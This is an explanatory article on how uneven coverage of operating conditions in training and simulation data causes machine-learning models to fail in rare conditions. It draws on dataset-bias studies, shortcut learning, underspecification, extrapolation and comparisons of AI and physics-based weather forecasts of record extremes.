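# Latent bias in training and simulation data, and AI errors in rare operating conditions

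## What is latent bias in a dataset?

Latent data bias is uneven coverage of operating conditions that does not show in a dataset's labels or in a model's overall test score. An operating condition is a circumstance in which a system must work, such as night, glare, high speed or an unusual shape. A machine-learning model is usually most accurate in the conditions that supplied most of its training examples. It can be much less accurate where examples were scarce, and the overall score can hide the difference. The problem arises wherever people train models on historical records or simulations, as they now do in weather forecasting, guidance and navigation, and engineering design.

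### The Air Force test

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his remarks. The program first used data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from above at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson put its accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent", although its confidence in its answers was 90%.

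The 90% in the headline, which Air Force Magazine (2021) reprinted in a news digest, is the program's estimate of its own reliability on data that it mostly got wrong. The headline is easy to misread as saying that the program had a 90% success rate until the angle changed, which nobody reported. Defense One gives no figure for the program's accuracy with the original sensor and says only that it performed well when conditions were perfect.

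The public account also omits the program's name, the number of images, and the rule for counting an answer as correct. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test cannot show how much of the loss came from the angle. In 2026 Air Force Times retold the story and wrote that the program had scored roughly 25% "in real conditions", a detail that is not in the original.

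This is an anecdote from a senior official, with no published data behind it. It is still useful because the program was both wrong and highly confident, which worried Simpson most. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. An operator who relied on the program's confidence would have had no warning of the error.

### Averages and categories

Training data are the examples a model learns from. Developers hold back other examples as test data and use the model's errors on them to estimate its errors on new inputs. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test data resemble the inputs the system will receive.

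A category is the set of inputs that share an operating condition: all the night images, say, or all the cases above a certain speed. (Many papers say group, subgroup or slice.) The per-category error is the error within one category. The average error is a single figure over the whole test set, in which each category counts by its number of examples. If category *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the test set and the model has error *eᵢ* there, then

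average error = *p₁e₁* + *p₂e₂* + … + *pₙeₙ*

A rare category has little effect on a model's overall accuracy, however badly the model does on it. For example, if 98% of the 10,000 cases in a test set are common and 2% are rare, a model that is right on 99.5% of the common cases and 77% of the rare ones has an overall accuracy of 99.05%.

| | Cases | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,800 | 99.5% | 49 |
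| Rare | 200 | 77% | 46 |
| All | 10,000 | 99.05% | 95 |

The model fails on almost one rare case in four, which is 46 times its error rate on common cases, and it still scores 99.05%. Had it failed on every rare case it would have scored 97.51%. Nearly half of its errors come from a fiftieth of the data. (With only 200 rare cases, the 77% is itself uncertain by several points.)

The average is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. If developers raise accuracy on the rare cases from 77% to 87%, the average rises by 0.2 percentage points. Raising accuracy on the common cases from 99.5% to 99.7% would increase it by almost the same amount, so the two improvements would rank equally by average score.

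A model's accuracy also depends on where and when it is used. A condition that makes up 2% of the test set may make up 20% of the cases in another place or season. There, the same model is right only 95% of the time, and its error rate is more than five times its rate on the test set.

Published figures sometimes show the pattern. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence platform. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time overall, but less than 30% of the time in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time overall. The Air Force Times article does not give the share of adverse cases, so readers cannot calculate Maven's accuracy in clear weather. It also gives no figure for human analysts in bad weather.

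### Rare, absent, or simulated wrongly

Different faults in the data can cause poor accuracy in a given condition, and a fix for one fault may have no effect on another.

A condition is rare if the training data contains few examples of it, however common it is in the world. Rush-hour traffic, for example, is rare in a dataset recorded mostly on Sunday mornings. Developers can collect more examples of a rare condition or give the existing ones more weight in training.

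When a dataset has no examples of a condition, there is nothing to give extra weight to, and the model must extrapolate from other conditions. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for a set of dataset-auditing tools, gives the example of vehicle images from three campaigns, one urban, one suburban and one rural, all in daylight. The collection looks varied and may cover each setting well, but it has no images taken at night or in bad weather, and more campaigns of the same kind would not add any.

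A dataset's size is therefore a bad proxy for its coverage. Coverage is how fully the dataset represents the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. According to DataEval, 100,000 images from a single afternoon at one location may cover that domain far worse than 5,000 gathered deliberately across sensors, times and places. Coverage also includes combinations of conditions. A dataset may have many images taken at night and many taken in rain, but none taken in rain at night. If Simpson was right to blame the training data, the Air Force program's data probably lacked some condition entirely, but nobody outside the program can check without the dataset.

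The remaining fault is harder to spot because the dataset contains examples of the condition, but they are inaccurate. Photographs of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from many angles are hard to find, and Defense One notes that researchers increasingly use synthetic training data, which are artificially generated images. Suppose a team renders ten thousand night scenes for a driving system, but its renderer leaves out the glare of oncoming headlamps. Anyone counting examples will conclude that the dataset covers night driving. The model will nevertheless learn to expect no glare at night, and giving those scenes more weight will reinforce the error. The simulation gap is the difference between simulated and real inputs, together with the loss of accuracy it causes.

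### Why the skew stays hidden

The skew is latent because it comes from how people collected the data, which datasets seldom record in full. A photograph may have the label "car" but no label for the photographer's habits, such as standing at the roadside at noon and waiting for a clear view. DataEval describes collection conditions as a latent variable, an unrecorded factor that a model can learn to exploit. The skew can arise without anyone making a mistake, since a condition may be scarce in the data because it is rare in nature or because the people with the sensors could not reach it.

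Testing often cannot reveal latent bias, because developers commonly gather one body of data and split it at random into training and test sets. A random split is meant to make the two sets similar, so the test set has the same skew as the training set. If 2% of the data comes from a rare condition, about 2% of the test set does too.

A test set that omits the rare condition altogether can give a model a higher score than one that includes it. In the example above, removing the 200 rare cases raises the model's score from 99.05% to 99.5%, even though it makes the test set worse.

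### "Name That Dataset"

The classic demonstration is *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), which examined twelve popular image datasets for object recognition. Most had been designed to be as varied as possible, and if that had worked, it should be hard to tell which dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros drew 1,000 images from each and trained a simple classifier to name the source. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

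When given only the cars, cropped from images in five of the collections, the classifier identified the source collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It could do this because the collections showed different kinds of cars and views under the same label, "car". The most recognisable crops showed that Caltech-101 favoured side views and ImageNet favoured racing cars.

Differences between datasets do little harm in themselves, so a second experiment matters more. Torralba and Efros trained models on each of six datasets to find images containing cars, then tested every model on all six. They scored the models by average precision, which is out of 100 and is high when a model ranks images with cars above those without. The mean score was 53.4 on held-out images from a model's own dataset and 27.5 on images from the other datasets.

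The results for individual models are more instructive than the mean. The model trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on its own test set and 26.7 on the other datasets. The model trained on PASCAL VOC, which has cars at less conventional angles, scored 35.2 on its own test set and 32.6 on the others. Among the six models, the Caltech-101 model ranked first on its own test set but fourth on the other datasets, while the PASCAL model moved from fourth to second.

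The size of these drops calls for some caution, because it reflects both skew and the difficulty of each dataset. Caltech-101 was easy for nearly every model. In the parallel task of finding images that contain people, the models trained on PASCAL and on ImageNet did better on other datasets than on their own. The methods are also long out of date, and the training sets were tiny by present standards, with 500 positive examples each.

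Torralba and Efros suspected several causes of dataset bias. Collectors select certain kinds of scene. Photographers frame objects in habitual ways; in an image search for mugs, almost all had their handles on the right. Annotators use different words for the same thing. A dataset may also lack good examples of what an object is not. If it has no pictures of empty water, for example, a model can learn to detect boats by detecting the sea. Torralba and Efros also acknowledged a problem that nobody has since solved. Measuring a dataset's bias properly would mean comparing it with the real visual world, which would require another dataset that might also be biased.

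The problem persists in larger collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with a modern neural network and three collections of web images, each with millions of images or more. The network identified the source correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers who tried the same task averaged 45.4%.

Researchers dispute what the network had detected. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring*, argue that much of it was image size. The three collections differ in typical resolution, and the usual resizing of every image to one format leaves faint traces of the original dimensions. They gave their own trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, one of the collections, and one network assigned 808 of them to DataComp. Networks they trained only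 on the distortions from resizing did slightly better than networks trained on the pictures. When they grouped images by content, without using the source labels, the groups matched the sources only 46.95% of the time.

This is a serious objection to the 84.7% figure, but it does not show that the datasets have similar contents. Grouping images by content mainly separates those that differ prominently, such as animals and street scenes, so two datasets can hold the same kinds of scene in quite different proportions without separating into groups. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) used a model to caption each image, then trained a classifier on the captions alone. The classifier identified the source dataset 63.8% of the time from short captions and 66.1% from long ones. Resolution can explain little of this accuracy, because the captions contain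 no pixels. So the contents do differ, though by less than 84.7% suggests. The resolution traces are also an example of latent bias, because the networks used them even though no label recorded them and people could barely see them after resizing.

Liu and He also repeated the second experiment with six collections. For each collection, the network trained on it had the lowest error on its held-out images. They measured error on a surrogate training task, not object recognition, so the result provides little evidence of how much the bias matters in practice. It does suggest that the home advantage found in small datasets in 2011 persists in larger ones.

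### Other meanings of "bias"

Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic distortion in a result. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, contrasts this with random error, which averages out. Latent data bias is a property of a dataset's coverage, but it can produce statistical bias in a test score. In the worked example, the system scored 99.05% on the test but was right 95% of the time in a place where the rare condition was more common. Collecting ten times as many test cases in the same way would shrink the random error but not the four-point gap.

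In public debate, bias more often means unfairness between people. Liu and He distinguish this from unrepresentative data with the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias yet extremely unrepresentative of the world. The aims also differ, because unequal accuracy between day and fog does not in itself wrong anyone. A manufacturer may reasonably respond to it by declaring that its drone must not fly in fog, but could not respond to poor accuracy on women's faces by declaring that the system is not designed for women.

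The methods still overlap. DataEval cites face recognition research in which gaps in the data produced differences in accuracy between demographic groups that the aggregate score did not show, the same problem as in the 98-to-2 weather example. Researchers in both fields compute the error for each category separately and try to correct imbalances by changing how much each category counts in training.

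## Why does a skewed dataset cause errors in rare conditions?

A skewed dataset can make a model worse in a rare condition in at least five ways. Training may sacrifice accuracy on the rare cases to fit the common ones, or there may be too few rare cases to learn from. The model may rely on a cue that works only in common conditions. Its behaviour in the rare condition may depend on chance, because neither training nor testing constrained it. And if the condition lies outside the range of the data, the model can only extrapolate the pattern it fitted within that range. Several of these can happen at once, but they produce different patterns of error. Whether reweighting the categories in training helps depends on which of them caused the errors.

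### Common cases dominate the average

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make some measure of error as small as possible on the training examples. This measure is the loss, and developers normally minimise its average. Like the average error, the average loss is a sum in which each category counts by its share:

average loss = *p₁L₁* + *p₂L₂* + … + *pₙLₙ*

Here *Lᵢ* is the average loss in category *i*. The shares *pᵢ* now come from the training set, so they affect the model as well as its score.

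Suppose that a quantity *y* depends on an input *x*. In the common regime *y* = *x*, in the rare one *y* = 2*x*, and *x* has the same spread in both. The common regime supplies 98% of the examples. The model is a single straight line through the origin, *y* = *wx*, so training has only the slope *w* to choose. With squared error as the loss, the average is

[0.98(*w* − 1)² + 0.02(*w* − 2)²] × (mean of *x*²)

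This is smallest where 0.98(*w* − 1) + 0.02(*w* − 2) = 0, which gives *w* = 1.02. The model's error is then 0.02*x* in the common regime and 0.98*x* in the rare one, which is 49 times as large.

With equal shares, the slope would be 1.5 and both errors would be 0.5*x*. Balancing moves error from one regime to the other without making the model more capable. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. It roughly halves the worst-category error but makes the average squared error on the original 98:2 mix nearly 13 times as high. The choice of loss also matters, because minimising the average absolute error on the 98:2 data gives a slope of exactly 1, with no influence from the rare regime.

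Ten times as much data in the same proportions would give the same slope. A more flexible curve wouldn't help either if *x* were its only input, because the prediction with the lowest average squared error at each *x* would still be 1.02*x*. The model needs an input that identifies the regime. With an input *r* that is 0 in the common regime and 1 in the rare one, a model of the form *y* = (*a* + *br*)*x* can fit both slopes exactly, whatever share of the data comes from each regime. Similarly, a model of braking distance has to fit a compromise between wet and dry roads only if its inputs contain no information about the road surface, or if it is too simple to use that information.

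Skew is also harmless here if the same rule holds in both regimes. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, trained a network to sort coloured handwritten digits into odd and even. The network still did well on digits in a colour left out of its final round of training, since colour has no bearing on whether a digit is odd or even. It did much worse on digits below five when that round left them out.

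This trade-off biases errors towards the common rule. In the example, the model underestimates the size of every rare case, even those in its training set. This is unusual because models normally do well on data they have already seen.

### Few examples give noisy estimates

Suppose the model does receive the regime as an input. If the data had no scatter, a single rare example would determine the rare slope. But real measurements scatter, and the uncertainty in an estimated slope shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. With 9,800 common examples, 200 rare ones and the same scatter in both, the rare slope is seven times as uncertain as the common one. The estimate might be 1.9 from one dataset and 2.1 from the next, but it is not biased towards the common rule.

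Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a category's loss depends on the amount of data. In simplified notation,

loss in a category ≈ *A*/*m*ᵃ + *B*/*n*ᵇ + *C*

where *m* is the number of training examples from that category and *n* is the number from all categories together. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate by training many models on datasets of different sizes and mixes. The first term covers what only the category's own examples can teach, and the second what any example can teach. *C* is a floor, the loss that remains however much data there is, for instance because the inputs lack some necessary information.

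Rolf and colleagues derive this form exactly for a simple case in which two categories follow the same linear rule but each has its own constant offset. Examples from both categories help to estimate the shared rule, but only a category's own examples help to estimate its offset. The expected squared error in a category is then the unavoidable noise multiplied by 1 + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of examples from that category, plus a term that shrinks as the total number of examples grows. With ten examples from the category, uncertainty about the offset adds 10% to the unavoidable error. With a thousand, it adds 0.1%.

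For a numerical case, take their classifier of small photographs, which had to decide whether the subject moves by air or by land. The categories were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). For animals the fit gave *A* ≈ 3.6, *a* = 0.47, *B* ≈ 0 and *C* ≈ 0.001. With the corresponding constants for vehicles, the formula gives these error rates for training sets of 10,000 images:

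| Animals in training | Vehicles in training | Error on animals | Error on vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9,500 | 19.6% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 14.2% | 2.0% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 6.7% | 2.7% |

These figures are calculated from the published constants, not measured. Replacing 4,500 vehicle images with animal images cuts the error on animals by about two thirds but adds only 0.7 points to the error on vehicles. Returns diminish within a category, since halving the error on animals takes more than four times as many animal images.

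The number of training examples from a category does not always matter this much. Rolf and colleagues also fitted the formula to a model that predicts star ratings from reviews of history and fantasy books. In a training set of 50,000 reviews, raising the number of history reviews from 2,500 to 25,000 lowers the predicted error on history by only about 0.002 stars, apparently because the model can learn how people praise and complain almost as well from fantasy reviews.

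The fitted constants are unstable, and Rolf and colleagues warn against relying on their exact values. They used ten small pilot samples to recommend what share of a new training set of 40,000 reviews should come from one genre, and the recommendations ranged from 0.002% to 82%. Alloula and colleagues later followed the same procedure with chest X-rays and also found the fits unstable. The constant that sets the first term was estimated at 278 for one sex, with a standard deviation of 647, and at zero for the other. They suggest this happened because some categories barely improved with more examples of their own, which left no curve to fit. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which factors matter than for forecasting an error rate.

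When a model has too few training examples of a rare condition, it usually does well on those examples and poorly on new ones. Its errors also change when developers retrain it on a fresh sample, whereas errors from the averaging trade-off hardly change.

### Cues that work only in common conditions

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a part of its input that helps prediction only during training. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines it by dividing the input into a core feature and a spurious one. During training, the spurious feature adds information about the correct answer that the core feature lacks, but it adds none when the model is in use.

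*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted cancer well in the collected photographs, but it would not help in a clinic that used the network before a doctor had examined the patient.

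Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested for shortcuts in models that control robots using camera images and a written instruction. In a simulator, they trained models on two tasks that involved bowls in different places. They recorded each task from a different camera position, so a model could identify the task from either the instruction or the viewpoint. Then they swapped the viewpoints, so that only a model that followed the instruction would go to the correct bowl. They counted a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl.

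Several models took the shortcut, but SmolVLA, one of the smaller ones, never did, even when the viewpoints differed most. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced its pretrained vision-and-language component with PaliGemma and trained it on the same data, it became the most shortcut-prone of their variants. Neither the component's size nor its general benchmark performance predicted whether a model took the shortcut. To see what each input contributed, the researchers also blocked the flow of information from one input at a time. Image information pushed the models towards the wrong task in the early layers of processing. In SmolVLA, the instruction largely reversed this in later layers, while in the shortcut-prone models its effect was weak or in the wrong direction.

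A skewed dataset thus lets a model learn a shortcut but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports similar evidence from classifiers trained on sounds paired with a misleading second sound, such as birds with wind. Removing the second sound significantly reduced performance for four of the five pairs, the exception being dogs with ticking clocks.

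Large collections are vulnerable to shortcuts because people often assemble them from smaller ones. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts in robot models to low variety within each component dataset and large differences between them. If one laboratory records only drawers against a white wall and another only cups against a grey one, a model can identify the task from the wall's colour. More recordings from the same two laboratories would strengthen that link. The "Name That Dataset" results suggest that a network could easily pick up such a difference.

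The ink recorded a doctor's judgement, which may have relied on information that is not in the photograph. A model that ignored the ink would probably score worse on a test set from the same source, so ordinary training favours the shortcut. The camera viewpoint, by contrast, added nothing to the instruction, so strictly it falls outside the definition above. A model that ignored the viewpoint could score just as well as one that used it, so the test score gives no reason to prefer either.

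Shortcut errors are easy to recognise once somebody suspects the cue, because the wrong answers are the ones the cue would predict. For example, the robot goes to the other bowl rather than to a random spot on the table. If the cue is unknown, the same errors can look like generally poor performance in the rare condition.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training is underspecified when it can produce many different models that score nearly the same on held-out data. These models may behave very differently in conditions missing from the test set, but developers who look only at the score have no basis for choosing among them.

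D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the parameters' starting values. They tested every copy on clean images and on artificially degraded ones. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on about 300 million other images. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation among copies in brackets.

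| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. Two standard deviations either side of the mean covered accuracies from about 15% to 25% on pixelated images, even though the models seemed identical. A copy's accuracy on clean images predicted its accuracy on degraded ones weakly at best.

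Underspecification does not explain the whole drop. All the ResNet-50 copies lost about 56 points on pixelated images, and a failure that every copy shares cannot come from the seed. Underspecification accounts for the spread around the mean, which is much smaller than the drop but still large enough to matter to a developer who trains one model and deploys it.

In an example closer to practical use, the same paper describes ten networks for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs that differed only in the random start of their final training stage. The networks differed more from one another in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two of them were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease to a similar degree, but their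 calibration differed on the new type. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

These networks are old, but the robot models that Gerigk and colleagues tested in 2026 also behaved very differently from one another after training on the same data. Those differences came from the models' design and earlier training, not from the seed.

Underspecification is apparent when developers retrain a model with a new random seed and its errors in the rare condition change while its overall score stays the same. A shortage of examples can look similar, since both leave the model's behavior in the rare condition poorly constrained, but underspecified models make different errors even when trained on exactly the same data.

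### Beyond the training range

When a condition lies outside the range of the training data, the model must extrapolate, and its prediction depends on its mathematical form.

A decision tree sorts an input into a group using a series of thresholds, such as whether *x* exceeds 2.9, and returns the average of the training examples in that group. Every input beyond the last threshold falls into the same group, so the prediction stays constant. Random forests and boosted trees average or add the predictions of many trees, so their predictions are also constant there.

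A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network combines many simple units, each of which returns zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. With a single input variable, their combination is a chain of straight segments, which can follow a curve closely if the segments are short. Beyond the last bend, the final segment continues in the same direction.

The form of a physical equation is fixed in advance, and the data determine only its constants. If the form is right and the constants are accurate, the equation also holds in conditions the data don't cover.

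*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) uses the curve *y* = *x*² to show how networks differ. If each kind of model learns the curve from examples with *x* between −3 and 3, a ReLU network continues past *x* = 3 roughly along the line *y* = 6*x* − 9, because the curve's slope at that point is 6.

| *x* | True value | Tree | ReLU network | Equation *y* = *cx*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
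| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 15 | 16 |
| 6 | 36 | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| 10 | 100 | 9 | 51 | 100 |

The figures are idealised, since a real tree levels off slightly below 9 and a trained network's last slope is only close to 6. All three models would score almost perfectly on held-out examples from the training range. More data from that range would not improve their predictions outside it, because the models would still follow a flat or sloping straight line there.

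Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the predictions of an idealised, infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range. The predictions became nearly linear almost at the edge of the training data.

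ReLU networks can therefore extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is made of straight lines. Rocha and colleagues give the example of *y* = |*x*|, which a ReLU network extrapolates with almost no error if its training range includes the bend at zero. But if the true curve is a sawtooth with fifty teeth and the data cover only three, the network has no way to determine where the others are.

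With several inputs, the range of a dataset depends on which combinations of values it contains, as well as the highest and lowest value of each input. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated a linear rule well when the training data extended in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when the data held one input constant or restricted some inputs to a single sign. They connect this to shortcuts. If camels appear only in deserts, the data has no camels on grass, and a model must extrapolate to that combination even though it has seen plenty of both.

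A sigmoid network fails differently. Its output levels off at both ends, as the output of each of its units does. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same for tanh, a related function. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on *x*² flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They also tested GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is standard in language models. The GELU network followed the curve better than the others up to *x* = 6, but at *x* = 200 it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

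These results come from small networks with few inputs. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that Kang and colleagues found a different pattern across eight datasets, using networks that take high-dimensional inputs. As inputs became less familiar, predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best single guess for the whole training set. Common categories dominate that guess, so the skew affects these networks too. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous than a runaway prediction, because people are less likely to suspect a middling value. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI weather models also tended to underestimate record heat, cold and wind.

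Physical equations can also fail. Their form may stop applying, as when someone stretches a spring so far that it deforms and the force is no longer proportional to the extension. Or the data may not determine their constants, as D'Amour and colleagues show with the standard equations for an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not *β* and *D* separately. Infections grow by about 10% a day if *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 5, or if *β* is 0.15 and *D* is 20. Yet the equations imply a peak with about 6% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 30% in the second. More early counts would not distinguish the two cases, but a separate study of how long patients stay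 infectious would.

Extrapolation errors generally grow with distance from the edge of the data, and the type of model determines their direction. A decision tree and a neural network that make similar predictions within the range of the data will often make different predictions outside it.

### Telling the causes apart

Developers cannot use the overall score to tell these causes apart, so they have to change one thing at a time and measure performance in the rare condition separately.

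| Cause | Check | Result that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging trade-off | Train a separate model on the rare cases | It beats the joint model on new rare cases | Add the condition as an input, use a more flexible model, or reweight |
| Too few examples | Retrain with half the rare examples | Error on new rare cases rises clearly | Collect more rare examples |
| Shortcut | Change the suspected cue and nothing else | The answer follows the cue | Collect examples that break the link |
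| Underspecification | Retrain with several seeds | Models disagree in the rare condition but score equally overall | Test that condition and select models by the result |
| Extrapolation | Compare the inputs with the training range | Error grows with distance from it | Extend the data, build in a known law, or exclude the condition from the operational design domain |

The checks are imperfect. A separate model trained only on the rare examples may do badly because it has too little data, even when the joint model does suffer from a trade-off. High error on rare training examples can also mean that the labels are wrong or that the condition is harder. Thick fog, for example, removes information from an image that reweighting the data can't restore.

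Measuring disagreement between models retrained with different seeds does not require correct answers, so developers can run the models on unlabelled images from a new site and look for inputs on which their outputs differ. Agreement is much weaker evidence of how reliable the models are. Outside the training range, fifty ReLU networks trained on *x*² would all continue along nearly the same straight line and would all be wrong. Models trained on the same ink-marked photographs might agree just as closely.

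One cause can also hide another. Suppose the team in the two-slope example has only five rare cases and adds the missing input. The trade-off disappears, but the rare slope is now estimated from five noisy measurements, and giving them more weight would not reduce the noise.

A wrong diagnosis can lead a team to collect data that reinforces the problem. If a driving system performs badly at night, for example, the team may conclude that it needs more night images. But if every night recording comes from one car with one camera, and the model has learned to recognise that camera, ten thousand more images from the same car will strengthen the shortcut. They will also raise the score on a night test set from that car. A few hundred night images from other cars, together with some daytime images from that one, would do more to break the link between the camera and night.

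## What happens when the historical record lacks the extremes?

The best-known AI forecasting models tend to underestimate the severity of record-breaking weather. Weather forecasting is a good field for studying this failure because it has decades of data and physics-based models for comparison. If an AI model misses a heatwave that a physics-based model predicts, the training data may be the cause, but if both miss it, the heatwave may simply have been hard to predict.

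### Physical and learned forecasts

A physical forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of motion to calculate what happens next. The usual standard of comparison is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 km wide, on 137 levels. HRES has errors because it approximates processes too small for the cells, but its predictions are not limited to the range of past weather.

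A learned forecast starts from a similar estimate but uses a neural network in place of the equations. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. DeepMind trained the model on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather known as a reanalysis. ECMWF produced ERA5 by combining historical observations with an earlier version of its physical model, which fills in places that have no instruments.

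Developers usually train data-driven weather models to minimise average error over the whole globe, so ordinary weather dominates the training. The models do very well on average scores. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), cites the finding that GraphCast beat the numerical model HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures.

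### The test on records

Zhang and colleagues tested GraphCast and two other learned models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on weather more extreme than anything in the training data for the same place and month. For each of 244,450 land cells outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They counted any value beyond those limits in 2020 as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

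With two readings a day, heat records made up about one in 1,100 of the year's temperature readings, too few to affect an average much. The counts overstate the number of separate events, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells. The records are also local, and a warm January day can set one at a temperature common in the same place in May.

Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the moment it describes). All three learned models had lower wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in short-range forecasts.

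The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts. If a model could never predict more than an old record of 38 °C, it would be at least one degree short on a 39 °C day and at least four degrees short on a 42 °C day. The real models were less rigid, but their errors followed the same pattern. HRES's error on cold records was nearly constant regardless of the margin, and it only mildly underestimated heat and wind records.

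The learned models also predicted too few record-breaking events and tended to fail on the same ones, so comparing several models would often not have revealed the error.

The result also held for 2018 and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for daily operation. Two details of the test design favoured the learned models, which strengthens the result. The GraphCast version tested on 2020 had also trained on data from 2018 and 2019, so some of the "records" may not have been new to it. The ERA5 data used for the learned models' starting conditions included observations from up to nine hours after the start of the forecast, compared with three hours for HRES.

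### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing only on days when a record occurred rewards models that predict extremes too often, because the test leaves out the days when they raise false alarms. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose that under certain conditions the temperature is 40 °C on one day in ten and 30 °C on the rest. The constant forecast with the lowest mean squared error is 31 °C. Its root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) over all days is 3 degrees, compared with 9.5 for a constant forecast of 40 °C. On the hot days alone, the 40 °C forecast has no error, while the 31 °C forecast is wrong by 9 degrees.

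Zhang and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They found no sign in the errors over all days that HRES was exaggerating in general. They also raised and lowered each model's forecasts by varying amounts and counted both missed records and false alarms, and HRES still did better than each learned model. When they selected cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, HRES again had the lower error. This last check avoids the dilemma, but it leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict.

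A later paper by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, complicates the earlier findings. It compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on records set in 2022, using the same 1979–2017 limits and judging all four models against the same ECMWF analysis. The table converts the paper's published rates into correct predictions and false alarms per 100 records that occurred, across forecasts of one to ten days.

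| | Heat: caught | Heat: false alarms | Cold: caught | Cold: false alarms | Wind: caught | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

HRES caught the most records of every kind and raised the most false alarms. For every 100 heat records, it caught 23 more than GraphCast and raised 69 more false alarms, or three for each extra record caught. A hospital that only has to call in extra staff may accept that ratio, while a factory that has to shut down may not.

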